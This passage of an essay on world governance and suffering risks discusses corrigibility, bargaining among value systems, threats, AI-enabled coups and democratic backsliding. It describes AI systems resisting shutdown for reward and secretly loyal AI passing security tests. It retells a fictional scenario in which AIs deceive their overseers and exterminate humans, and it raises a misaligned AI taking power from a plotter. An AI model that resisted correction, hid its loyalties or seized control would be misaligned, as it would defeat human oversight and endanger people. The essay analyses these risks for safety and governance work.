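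Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) shows why this is hard to build. Suppose an AI expects 100 points if it keeps working and 10 if someone presses its off switch. It has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch. If being switched off earned it 200 points instead, it would have a reason to make them press it. If designers added 90 points to the original 10 whenever someone pressed the switch, the AI would have nothing to gain either way, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in the machines it built.

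Another approach is to leave the AI unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such an AI can have a reason to let people stop it. If a plan is equally likely to gain 10 points or lose 8, going ahead gains 1 point on average. If the AI waits, and people who know whether the plan is good stop it only when it is bad, the average gain is 5. The benefit of waiting disappears once the AI is certain about the plan, and a sovereign that could predict people better than they could predict themselves might often be certain. The method also protects only those whose wishes the AI is trying to learn. If its overseers did not care about its worker robots, the AI would learn that it could ignore the robots too.

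An AI that its overseers can always correct is not fully sovereign, because the people who can switch it off or rewrite it have final authority. If one person could do this, the singleton would be a dictatorship administered by a very capable AI. Correction might also increase suffering, for example if overseers who wanted cheap labour rewrote an AI that was protecting digital minds.

Developers could keep an AI correctable at first and let it become sovereign later. Gloor favours correctable systems because they give people longer to notice flaws. He also suggests starting with a limited AI that prevents arms races and makes the world more stable, without yet trying to capture everything humans value. But some flaws might appear only when the AI begins to design new kinds of mind, perhaps centuries after the overseers have given up control.

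A sovereign could instead be built to reflect, such as by repeating its extrapolation of human wishes every century. This could correct mistakes caused by missing facts or arguments, but it couldn't be relied on to correct a mistake in the process itself. If the sovereign's model of human beings underestimated pity, each repetition would underestimate it again, and the matching results would look like confirmation.

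Finding that kind of error would take someone who did not share it. The designers could give a group of humans, or a separately built AI, a lasting veto over the sovereign's creation of new kinds of mind, but no power to give it orders. The supreme agency would then consist of the machine and the group together. This limit would prevent the group from setting up a cruel programme of its own, but also from rescuing minds that were already suffering.

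## Can many value systems bargain their way to a single shared order?

People with different values could probably agree on a single order, and their bargain could prevent a great deal of suffering, because those who cause suffering as a side effect would often lose little by stopping. Whether it did would depend on who took part and what each side could do to the others if talks failed. The deal would also have to hold once one side became strong enough to break it.

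### Trading across moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the paper's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither would have done this alone, but each makes a small sacrifice for something they value more.

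People who completely disagree about one issue can still trade if they agree about another. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead.

Ord pictures every possible outcome as a point on a graph, with one axis for each person's moral view. One point, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, represents what happens if they make no deal. People who trade freely will reject any outcome they consider worse than this default, so anyone who can change the default can change the deal.

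*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the idea to control of the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of taking over and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the expected value for each is 50. They could instead agree to keep some of every species but remove 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as winning, so each side would get 60 for certain.

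Both sides gain from bargaining because they care most about different animals. If instead one side wanted to turn all matter into paperclips and the other wanted staples, and neither minded taking risks, splitting the matter would be worth no more to them than fighting for it.

Each side's share depends on its power, or as Tomasik puts it, "might makes right". Suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight and the welfarists 20. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would expect from fighting. On the curve Tomasik uses for illustration, the welfarists end up with about 34 and the ecologists with about 88, which is better for both than fighting.

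Tomasik considers compromise one of the most important causes for people who want to reduce suffering. For a time, this led him to think that even someone who cares only about suffering might want to prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics. He argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that most such disasters would leave survivors, who would be more likely to fight one another and to race to build AGI. He thought the future after a race might be 10 to 1,000 per cent worse than a cautious, cooperative one.

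In July 2015 he added a note saying he no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AGI. He had come to think that some disasters, such as an attack with engineered germs, were too likely to kill everyone rather than just cause chaos, and an extinct humanity would not spread suffering into space. He treated AGI differently because a machine that killed everyone would probably settle space anyway. He still valued compromise, and he insisted in the essay that nobody should ever support a catastrophe, since so many other people care deeply about preventing one. His change of mind depends on a guess about how many disasters would leave survivors, and on a view of extinction that most people reject.

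### A bargain over suffering

A simple example shows why a bargain could help. Side A wants as much economic output as possible and has a 90 per cent chance of winning control of the world. Side B wants no suffering and has a 10 per cent chance. If A wins, it will use the cheapest methods, which produce 100 units of output and 100 of suffering. If B wins, it will shut down the economy, leaving no output and no suffering. A contest therefore yields an average of 90 units of output and 90 of suffering.

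Suppose that humane methods would reduce output by only 5 per cent and remove all but 5 units of suffering. If B gives up its chance of winning in return for a promise that A will use these methods, the result is 95 units of output and 5 of suffering. A prefers 95 units of output to 90, and B prefers 5 units of suffering to 90.

A accepts the deal because humane methods would reduce its output by less than it expects to lose in a contest with B. If B had only a 1 per cent chance of winning, A would expect 99 units of output from a contest and would refuse to settle for 95. But if A could convert its economy gradually, with each step giving up the same output for the same reduction in suffering, B's 1 per cent chance would be enough to secure a fifth of the change, leaving output at 99 and suffering at 81. A small minority can therefore achieve a lot only when humane methods sacrifice little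 output.

Tomasik compares suffering of this kind to pollution. People who want to prevent it could give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled, and in return others would run slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a similar reason for hope. Even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority that does care could bargain for much better treatment as long as it takes few resources to provide.

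Nobody knows how large these gains would be in practice. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, Tomasik tried to estimate the value of promoting cooperation but described his figures as "noisy and arbitrary".

### Threats

The same two sides can reach a much worse deal. Suppose A can threaten to create 200 units of suffering if talks collapse. B will accept any deal that causes less than that, including one in which A takes control, keeps its old methods and causes 100. A gets 100 units of output instead of 95, and B gets more suffering than the 90 it expected from a contest. If one such threat in twenty fails and A carries it out, average suffering rises to 105 (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 200).

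The threat works only because B cares about suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried a threat out. If some threats were carried out, they might cancel most of the good in the future while using only a small fraction of the world's resources, because on many views bad things count for more than good ones. MacAskill warns in his Forethought summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, that the future could "even end up worse than nothing".

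Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and that there is little public writing about them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Their argument shows that threats could ruin a bargain, but not how often they would.

Trades and threats can be hard to tell apart, since in both cases B gives A something to cause less suffering. One test is to ask what A would have done if B had never existed. A company that already uses painful methods because they are cheap is selling a real improvement when it agrees to stop, whereas one that builds torture chambers so that somebody will pay to close them is making a threat. But rewarding people for stopping harm gives them a reason to start causing it, and they can claim that they had planned to do it anyway.

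B could refuse to give in to any threat. If A believed this, it would gain nothing by threatening. But A might not believe it, and B would then have to hold firm while A carried out the first threat. Baumann proposed another defence in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). An AI could be designed to also care about something harmless and arbitrary, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of an exact size. An enemy would then threaten to make the sphere, and if the AI refused and the enemy carried out the threat, there would be no additional suffering. For this to work, the AI would have to give in to threats about the sphere as readily as to threats of torture, or its enemies would go back to threatening torture.

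A singleton could outlaw threats once it existed, but any threats that shaped its founding would already have been made. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which two AI systems hostile to human interests have gathered conventional and biological weapons, but estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world. They offer a deal to a third AI, which serves the United States. The third AI would probably win a war, but it wants to avoid the deaths and is unwilling to risk losing everything. It settles for a quarter of space on behalf of the United States and its allies, and leaves the rest to the other two. Dividing space by each side's chance of victory would have given the two hostile AIs about a tenth. The scenario shows how the side with more to lose can end up with a poor deal even when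 it is stronger, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

### Those who refuse and those without a seat

Some parties would rather gamble than compromise. Tomasik imagines an agent who wants to build one enormous happy brain and believes that doubling its size makes it four times as valuable. Half of all matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, but a 50 per cent chance of getting all the matter is worth half the maximum on average, so the agent would keep fighting. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare, since most people satisfy their most important wishes first and care less about each further gain.

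Other people refuse because they hold something sacred. Offering them money to give it up can make them less willing to compromise, but they may agree if the other side makes a concession on something it holds sacred. Similar values can also be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Annie and Bob, who both care above all about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because an act of worship meant only for Annie's god cannot also honour Bob's.

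The most dangerous party would be one that wanted suffering for its own sake, such as a sadist or a fanatic who believes that sinners deserve endless pain. Humane methods could not satisfy both this party and B, because B wants to prevent the suffering that the other wants. They could trade only if this party also wanted something else, such as land or honours, which B might offer in exchange for fewer victims.

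A bargain that gives every party some of what it wants could give a sadist some victims. If the bargain covered a large part of space, even a tiny concession could amount to an s-risk, meaning a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The other parties could refuse any deal that includes torture, but if the sadist was powerful enough to cause more suffering without a deal, even a party that opposes torture might prefer to sign.

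Beings without power face a different problem, because nobody needs their agreement. A trade can easily harm outsiders, a possibility Ord leaves until the end of his paper. If B did not exist and A split into two factions that both wanted output, the factions would bargain over who got which factories. Both could be happy with the result while suffering stayed at 100.

Someone else would have to speak for these beings, as the animal welfarists do for wild animals. In another of Tomasik's examples, a robotics company trains its robots with an algorithm that works well but causes them pain. Campaigners demand a ban, and after a long debate the legislature allows the algorithm only where the company can convince an ethics committee that it is necessary. The robots suffer much less, though they took no part in the debate. Their protection depends on how much power the campaigners have, not on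 how much the robots suffer. The campaigners could also trade this protection away for something they cared about more, and the robots could not object.

Giving the robots seats of their own would make them less dependent on campaigners, but it would bring back the problem of copied voters.

### Promises and who keeps them

In the example of A and B, A has a reason to break its promise as soon as B has given up. Returning to its old methods would raise A's output from 95 to 100, and B could no longer do anything about it. People normally rely on courts to enforce contracts, but no court has authority over two powers that are competing to rule the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would remove the need for trust.

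The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes one way to reach a shared order. Two rival powers jointly design an AI whose only goal is to carry out their agreement, and it gradually replaces the AI systems each already has. If one side tries to back out when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that now serve the agreement, as well as all of its rival's machines. Each side could hide a data centre full of older systems, but the new AI would search for it. The method works only if people can reliably give a superintelligence the goal they intend.

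In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China use this method in 2029 to end an arms race. Their AI systems propose a joint successor called Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. But both systems have secretly been pursuing their own goals, and they design Consensus-1 to serve those instead. The systems reach a real compromise and keep to it, but humans were never party to it. In 2030, once Consensus-1 no longer needs humans, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

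The scenario is fiction, so it is little evidence of how likely such a betrayal is. But it illustrates a weakness in any bargain that people conduct through agents smarter than they are. People can check that the two sides' machines have reached an agreement but may be unable to check its terms. The scenario also ends in extinction rather than an obvious s-risk. Consensus-1 keeps scans of human brains and breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does, and the scenario leaves open whether any of them suffers.

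The same team's 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a deal the team would prefer. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to verified limits that delay superintelligence until 2040, spread its benefits widely and keep the arrangement reversible. A deal that people can cancel is less secure against cheating, but it lets them act if they discover they have been deceived.

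Distance would make enforcement harder. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Delegates sent as radio signals from the edge would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and the decisions would take as long to travel back. A trillion years would allow roughly 10,000 sessions, or fewer after accounting for the expansion of space. The congress could send inspectors back with its decisions, but a galaxy breaking the rules could destroy the inspectors and deny it.

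He suggests putting members of every faction in each galaxy, so that they can watch one another without waiting for the congress. Settling everything before the first probes leave Earth would be simpler. The factions could divide space between them, or they could remove the temptation to grab extra territory by agreeing on one package of values and sending it everywhere. In either case, the machines on board the probes would have to keep to the agreement for billions of years. Tomasik doubts that such complex systems could do this, while Finnveden and colleagues think they probably could.

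### How many powerholders?

The more parties there are to a bargain, the more likely it is that at least one of them cares about any given thing. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) uses simple models to estimate the best number of powerholders, meaning people or groups with a real share in deciding how the future goes. The estimate is between about 10,000 and 1,000,000, if powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do.

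One model concerns rare people whom Forethought calls "bodhisattvas", who hold the correct moral view and want to use as much of the universe as possible to promote it. Most other people, the "easygoers", care mainly about what happens nearby, so the bodhisattvas can buy distant galaxies cheaply. Their only competitors are "rivals", who want the same galaxies for something incompatible. In the model, the value of the future equals the bodhisattvas' share of the total resources held by bodhisattvas and rivals.

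If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, a group of 100 powerholders has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one, a group of 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and a group of 100,000 is almost certain to include one. After that, adding people brings in bodhisattvas and rivals in the same proportion, so the expected value stops rising. Forethought estimates that somewhere between one person in four and one in a million is a bodhisattva, so the benefit of adding powerholders might continue until the group reaches about a million.

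Another model covers a world where most people want vast resources for themselves but also care slightly about a shared cause, such as ending factory farming. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls such causes moral public goods. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on the cause a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own projects. Nobody will pay for it alone. But if 2,000 people each agree to give a dollar if the others do too, each gives up one dollar for a result they value at two. The agreement is worthwhile once more than 1,000 people join. Forethought guesses that people might value such causes as little as a millionth as much as their own projects, so the benefit of larger numbers again levels off at about a million people.

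Larger groups may also think better. A single ruler hears mostly flattery, and Forethought expects that ten to a hundred powerholders who disagree would correct most of this. Adding more powerholders, up to about 10,000, makes it more likely that someone will use AI to search every known moral view for ideas that others have missed.

The best group size falls to about 10,000 when Forethought adds "destroyers" to the model of bodhisattvas and rivals. A destroyer would ruin everything if he could, for instance by setting off a physical process that destroyed the universe. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage unnoticed, so it gives this model less weight.

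As Forethought acknowledges, all these numbers depend heavily on guesses. It suspects that the true optimum is higher than its range, partly because the models leave out fairness and the bad character of people who seize power. A small group would probably also be much less diverse than the models assume. If fifty employees of one AI company staged a coup, their range of values might be closer to that of five random people than to that of fifty.

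The models measure the chance of a near-best future, which is different from the risk of extreme suffering. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines a near-best future as one with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. He says the series is mostly about improving good futures, not avoiding terrible ones. If happiness and suffering counted equally, a universe that was 95 per cent happy and 5 per cent miserable would score 90 per cent and count as near-best, although it would contain an s-risk. An empty universe would score zero but contain no suffering. In the model with destroyers, the worst possible outcome is also worth zero, so no outcome in that model represents a future full of torture.

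Some of the reasoning still applies to suffering. A group needs at least one member who will bargain on behalf of victims, and such people are probably much more common than bodhisattvas, because opposing agony doesn't require a correct theory of what is best. If one person in a hundred would bargain this way, a group of 500 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. A ban on torture is also a plausible moral public good, since nearly everyone wants it a little but few would give up much to secure it alone. So going from one ruler to a few hundred might bring most of the benefit.

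The effect of cruel powerholders depends on whether they can act alone. If each powerholder had his own territory, as under a treaty regime, adding more of them would make it more likely that someone cruel would control some part of space. If they had to decide together by majority, the others would outvote a few cruel members. Adding powerholders would also create more opportunities for threats. Ten powerholders form 45 pairs, while 10,000 form almost 50 million, and a single pair could cause a disaster if nobody enforced a rule against threats.

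### A fixed bargain, a parliament or separate territories

The parties could write all the terms of their bargain at the start and build machines to enforce them. This fixed bargain would be the most stable arrangement, since no later majority could undo it. Each party could hold the machines to the text, but beings the text didn't mention would have no claim on anyone. If the founders wrongly believed a kind of robot felt nothing, A's promise to use humane methods might not cover it, and A would have no reason to reopen the deal.

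The terms would also depend on when the parties signed. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people now want things they can get enough of, such as a comfortable life, so a deal made soon could satisfy them with few resources. Once they were rich enough to have these things, they might care mostly about goals that could absorb any amount of resources, and every concession would leave less for those goals. People who want to protect digital minds may therefore get better terms early, although they will know less about which minds need protection.

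A standing parliament of values would keep the bargain open to revision. Each value system would have delegates who answered to its supporters and could propose changes as people learned more. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) examines whether five arguments for democracy will still hold in the far future. Two of them are that democracy corrects policy mistakes and that it helps people with reasonable disagreements to compromise. Both would apply to a parliament of values, provided the delegates could still change their minds and their votes still controlled the machines.

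The voting rule would make a large difference. If A had 90 per cent of the seats and the majority decided everything, A could choose 100 units of output and 100 of suffering without talking to B. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Ord suggest a different rule for individuals who are unsure which moral theory is right: each option should win with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Under that rule B would have a 10 per cent chance of getting its way. A would again expect only 90 units of output from a vote, so it would have a reason to offer humane methods first. But a group of sadists with 1 per cent of the seats would have a 1 per cent chance of getting their way, so the rule would be safe only if the founders had put torture beyond the reach of any vote.

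Majority rule has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a majority could ban things that matter enormously to a minority, and so rule out the best futures. But a majority could also ban the cruelties that a few people most wanted to commit. Someone mainly concerned with suffering should therefore worry less than Moorhouse and MacAskill do about losing the best futures.

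Dividing territory would need the least agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a peaceful version, in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a utopia and a small group of utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, takes all the other galaxies. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. A and B would gain nothing from such a split. If A took 90 per cent of the territory and B took 10, A would produce 90 units of output and 90 of suffering, while B's part would stay empty. These totals equal the average result of a contest. B would do much better by giving A all the territory in return for humane methods everywhere.

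Separate territories would also be the arrangement least accountable to anyone who suffered inside them, because each owner would answer only to himself. They could last a very long time if they were easy to defend. An owner might learn from a kinder neighbour, but nobody could make him do so.

The parties could combine these arrangements by dividing territory for most purposes, banning torture and threats everywhere, and letting a parliament decide which new kinds of mind the ban covers. They would have to give inspectors access to every territory, which would weaken the privacy that made division attractive. The parliament's decisions would also have to bind owners who profited from the new minds. If each owner could veto an extension of the ban, the owner of a billion suffering workers could demand payment for every one he agreed to protect.

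## Can one form turn into another?

Any of these orders could turn into another, so it makes sense to judge each partly by what it might become. Suppose that over some long period a world democracy would cause 10 units of suffering, a treaty regime 20 and a dictatorship 1,000. If the democracy has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship early on and the treaty regime has a 1 per cent chance, the expected total is about 60 units for the democracy and 30 for the treaty regime. On these invented numbers, the treaty regime is the safer choice even though the democracy would cause less suffering while it lasted.

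Changes that nobody can undo matter most, and the moment when a change becomes irreversible may pass without anyone noticing.

### A democracy captured from within

Today the people who end a democracy are often its elected leaders. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey by V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, found 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025. In 32 of them the government had stepped up censorship of the media, in 30 it had increased repression of civic groups, and in roughly half it had undermined elections. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party came to power in 2010. His government gradually removed the checks on its power, and V-Dem has classed the country as an autocracy from 2018. The survey also found that political torture had become substantially worse in 33 countries over the past decade.

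The leader of a world democracy could take the same steps, but he would still need people to obey him. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops into the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. Robots that obeyed only the president could have kept the legislators out.

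*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways to seize power without much human help. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train its systems to obey them, and military robots running those systems could pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking until they were strong enough to take over. Secret loyalty is probably the hardest of these to stop, because a government could buy the robots without knowing about it. AI systems that helped build their successors could also pass the loyalty on.

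Davidson and his colleagues want developers to forbid their systems from helping with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest ones with several institutions. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the developers, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of a world government's robots, a traitor at one company would face the other two-thirds. But this would not stop a president who lawfully commanded all the robots, so they would also have to refuse the president's unlawful orders.

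Voters can still reverse the capture, but only as long as whoever wins an election gains command of the armed machines. Command could stop passing to the winner even while elections continued as normal. An opposition leader might then win and become president while the machines still obeyed the loser.

### Inspectors who become a government

A treaty body could grow into a government through steps that each look reasonable. At first its inspectors visit only the data centres that states have declared. After one state hides a data centre, the members let inspectors search anywhere without notice. They then give the body troops to use against states that turn inspectors away. They also let it tax computer chips, so that no member can stop its work by withholding money. The body's own court settles disputes about the limits of its powers.

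Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. In 1787 delegates met to revise the Articles of Confederation, which loosely joined thirteen American states. They instead wrote a constitution for a national government, to take effect once nine states ratified it, although the Articles required all thirteen to approve any change. Courts can also extend a treaty's reach. In 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European Community law overrode conflicting national laws, although this was not explicit in the founding treaty.

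Neither change produced a tyranny. In *Singleton*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes growing centralisation as a seemingly universal feature of modern politics that has not yet led to tyrannical regimes. But the European Union still has no army of its own, and Britain was able to leave it in 2020. A treaty body that had to stop every state from building forbidden weapons would need to be much stronger.

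The change becomes irreversible when the members could no longer defeat the treaty body even by acting together. If ten states have 10 units of military force each and the body has 55, it can defeat any five of them, but six could shut it down. If its force grows to 101, or the states disarm, even all ten together could not. But if the states are strong enough to stop a tyrannical body, they are also strong enough to defy a good one, for instance to keep their torture camps open.

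If each state could recall its own contingent, the body would stay weaker for longer. Its members could also plan for it becoming a government. Governments usually appoint the heads of inspection agencies. That may be adequate for an agency that counts computer chips, but if the agency came to rule the world, its leaders would never have faced an election, and the people they ruled would have no established way to remove them.

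### An AI project that outgrows its founders

The first project to build AGI could come to rule the world without intending to. Forethought's note on AGI and world government points out that someone must decide which goals and rules the AI follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve later changes. If the AI then rapidly became superintelligent, the board would control an AI that nobody else could match. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop rivals from developing superintelligence, and claim the resources of space. It calls this speculative, and assumes that people can make the AI follow the board's wishes. If they cannot, the result may be an AI sovereign.

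Who could stop the project depends on who runs it. A government can monitor a private company and take it over by force. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make advanced chips until they received a copy of the AI. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain, because it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps control of the whole chip supply chain.

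Forethought still prefers a consortium, because if one member became authoritarian the others could oppose it. A company's AI might obey only the chief executive, who could then become a dictator. A consortium therefore makes a world government more likely, but makes that government less likely to be a dictatorship. That is worthwhile if some project is going to dominate the world anyway, but not if a weaker project would have left several powers in place. Forethought acknowledges that its advice covers only the world-government scenario and is not a judgement about what would be best overall.

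It would also limit the consortium to democracies, partly because of a survey in 24 countries. Across the full survey, 64 per cent approved of having their country run by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. The difference is large, but the question was about national government, and nearly a third is still worrying. But Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the data centres.

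The founding states lose control once they can no longer shut down the data centres, cut off supplies or take back the AI by force. After that, they would regain power only if the project chose to return it. Outsiders might not notice when control is lost, because the project's staff would know far more than anyone else about what the AI could do. An interim agreement helps only if the founders replace it before they lose control. Forethought's draft treaty allows up to five years after the creation of AGI to settle permanent rules, which would be far too long if superintelligence arrived within months.

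### A ruler who hands over to machines

A dictator or a parliament could lose power to AI systems that never disobeyed an order. Suppose a ruler answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and his AI adviser answers 99 per cent correctly, with independent errors. When they disagree, the adviser is right about 96 per cent of the time (0.198 / 0.206). The ruler learns that overruling it is usually a mistake, so he stops checking its advice and then lets it decide routine matters. The officials who once made those decisions retire, nobody learns their jobs, and eventually the ruler signs whatever the system proposes.

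Rulers have lost power to their servants before. In the Frankish kingdom, officials called mayors of the palace governed in the name of the Merovingian kings for decades, until one of them, Pepin the Short, deposed the last king in 751. In Japan, shoguns governed for centuries while emperors kept the throne. The emperor's supporters overthrew the last shogunate in 1868 with the armies of powerful domains such as Satsuma and Chōshū. A ruler whose only army was the machines would have no such allies.

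Seizing power with AI could make this more likely. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could therefore take power for itself. The commenter also considers the case where the AI takes over a country and hands power straight back to the plotter, which would suggest that it really was obedient. That would be some evidence, but an AI with other plans might do the same if it still needed the plotter's authority or expected a better chance to take power later.

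The ruler can no longer take power back once no person or independent machine can run the state without the system. This point is especially hard to recognise because the system may still obey all his orders. To avoid reaching it, he could keep a rival system built by a separate team, train people to run essential services, and regularly practise governing without the main system. These precautions cost money and seem pointless while the system's advice is good. If the system's goal gave no weight to suffering, he might discover this only after he could no longer do anything about it.

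### How often democracies break down and recover

Only the capture of democracies has produced enough cases for statistics. V-Dem uses ratings from thousands of country experts to sort states into four groups. A liberal democracy has free and fair elections, courts and a legislature that restrain the government, and equal protection of civil liberties. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections but weaker restraints. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. A closed autocracy does not let voters choose which party governs. Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but some cases are borderline, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

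V-Dem calls a country "autocratizing" when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on its electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1. Of the 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025, 28 had been democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 had become autocracies. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of V-Dem research on a European Commission website, reports that roughly 80 per cent of democracies break down once autocratization takes hold. Ten countries that began as autocracies were democratizing in 2025, and seven of them had become democracies.

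Most democracies that have a bad year face much lower odds of breakdown than these shares, because the threshold leaves out democracies that stopped a small decline early. The 2025 figures also leave out changes that had already succeeded or failed. A simpler measure is the number of democracies, which fell from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, a net loss of about 1 per cent a year. The net figure doesn't show how many democracies broke down or how many new ones replaced them, which matters because a world government would have no other democracies to replace it.

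Scholars also disagree about how far to trust the ratings. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline, and that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that they had found little sign of this. The size of the decline also depends on how countries are weighted. On V-Dem's figures, democracy is back to its 1995 level for the average country but to its 1978 level for the average person, because India and other populous states have become less democratic.

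In 2025, two groups of researchers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether democracies recover. Marina Nord and others at V-Dem identified 102 "U-turns" since 1900, in which a country became more autocratic and then quickly reversed course, and found that 90 per cent restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked only at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. Since 1994, nearly 90 per cent of these countries had failed to maintain their restored level of democracy for five years, whereas about 82 per cent had maintained it before 1994. The text gives 21 recent cases and the percentages imply 19, but either number supports the same conclusion.

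Both findings can be true, because one measures whether countries recover and the other whether the recovery lasts. Bianchi and colleagues also point out that a U-turn can begin and end in autocracy, as more than half of those in an earlier V-Dem list did. The two recent recoveries that lasted five years were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Somer and McCoy (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, also found that of 25 countries whose democracies had eroded under elected governments since 1990, four regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Three of the four recoveries were recent, however, so some may still last.

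New governments often keep the excessive powers their predecessors created. Zambia's previous government imprisoned Hakainde Hichilema. He won the presidency in 2021 and promised democratic reform, but his government later restricted opposition parties. Judges loyal to the old government can also block reform, as members of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal have done since 2023. A world government that recovered from tyranny would inherit the tyrant's surveillance system, and its new leaders might have good reasons to keep it, such as catching his supporters.

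More encouragingly, a policy brief from the V-Dem Institute concludes that consolidating authoritarian rule is becoming much harder. According to Re: Russia, the institute's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, observes that democracies now erode more slowly, and usually less violently, than they did in the twentieth century. But the brief also reports that pressure from international actors seems to have helped reverse many declines, and under a singleton there would be no outside actors to apply that pressure.

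### Armstrong's reading of history

Armstrong reads the longer historical record more hopefully. He suggests that dictatorships are not "attractors", or states that governments naturally settle into. Regimes seem especially likely to get worse just after a dramatic or violent change, but are unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. He is also impressed by how steadily some partial democracies have improved. He reached these conclusions by "eyeballing" examples, as part of a plan for research he hoped others would carry out.

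Chong and Gradstein's *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* offers some support for the claim about dictatorships. Using V-Dem data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, it finds that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after accounting for historical composition. The claim about later generations has exceptions. Chile had elected its governments since 1932 when its army took power in 1973, and Venezuela had been a democracy for about four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. The United States may become a harder test of that claim. Nord and colleagues judge that American democracy fell to its 1965 level in 2025, mainly because the presidency gained power at Congress's expense. They still class the country as a democracy, with elections largely unaffected, so this is not yet the kind of turn that Armstrong thinks unlikely.

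Armstrong recommends holding his conclusions weakly. The best evidence would come from large, isolated, modern democracies, but he knows of no good example. He still proposes studying isolated societies, including villages, where people can watch one another almost as closely as a future government might. Researchers could then model particular causes of change, fit the models to some countries and test them on others.

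His standard for success also leaves out most potential victims. He calls a singleton acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. A singleton that kept factory farms, or treated digital minds the way those farms treat animals, could meet that standard.

### Is change for the better as likely?

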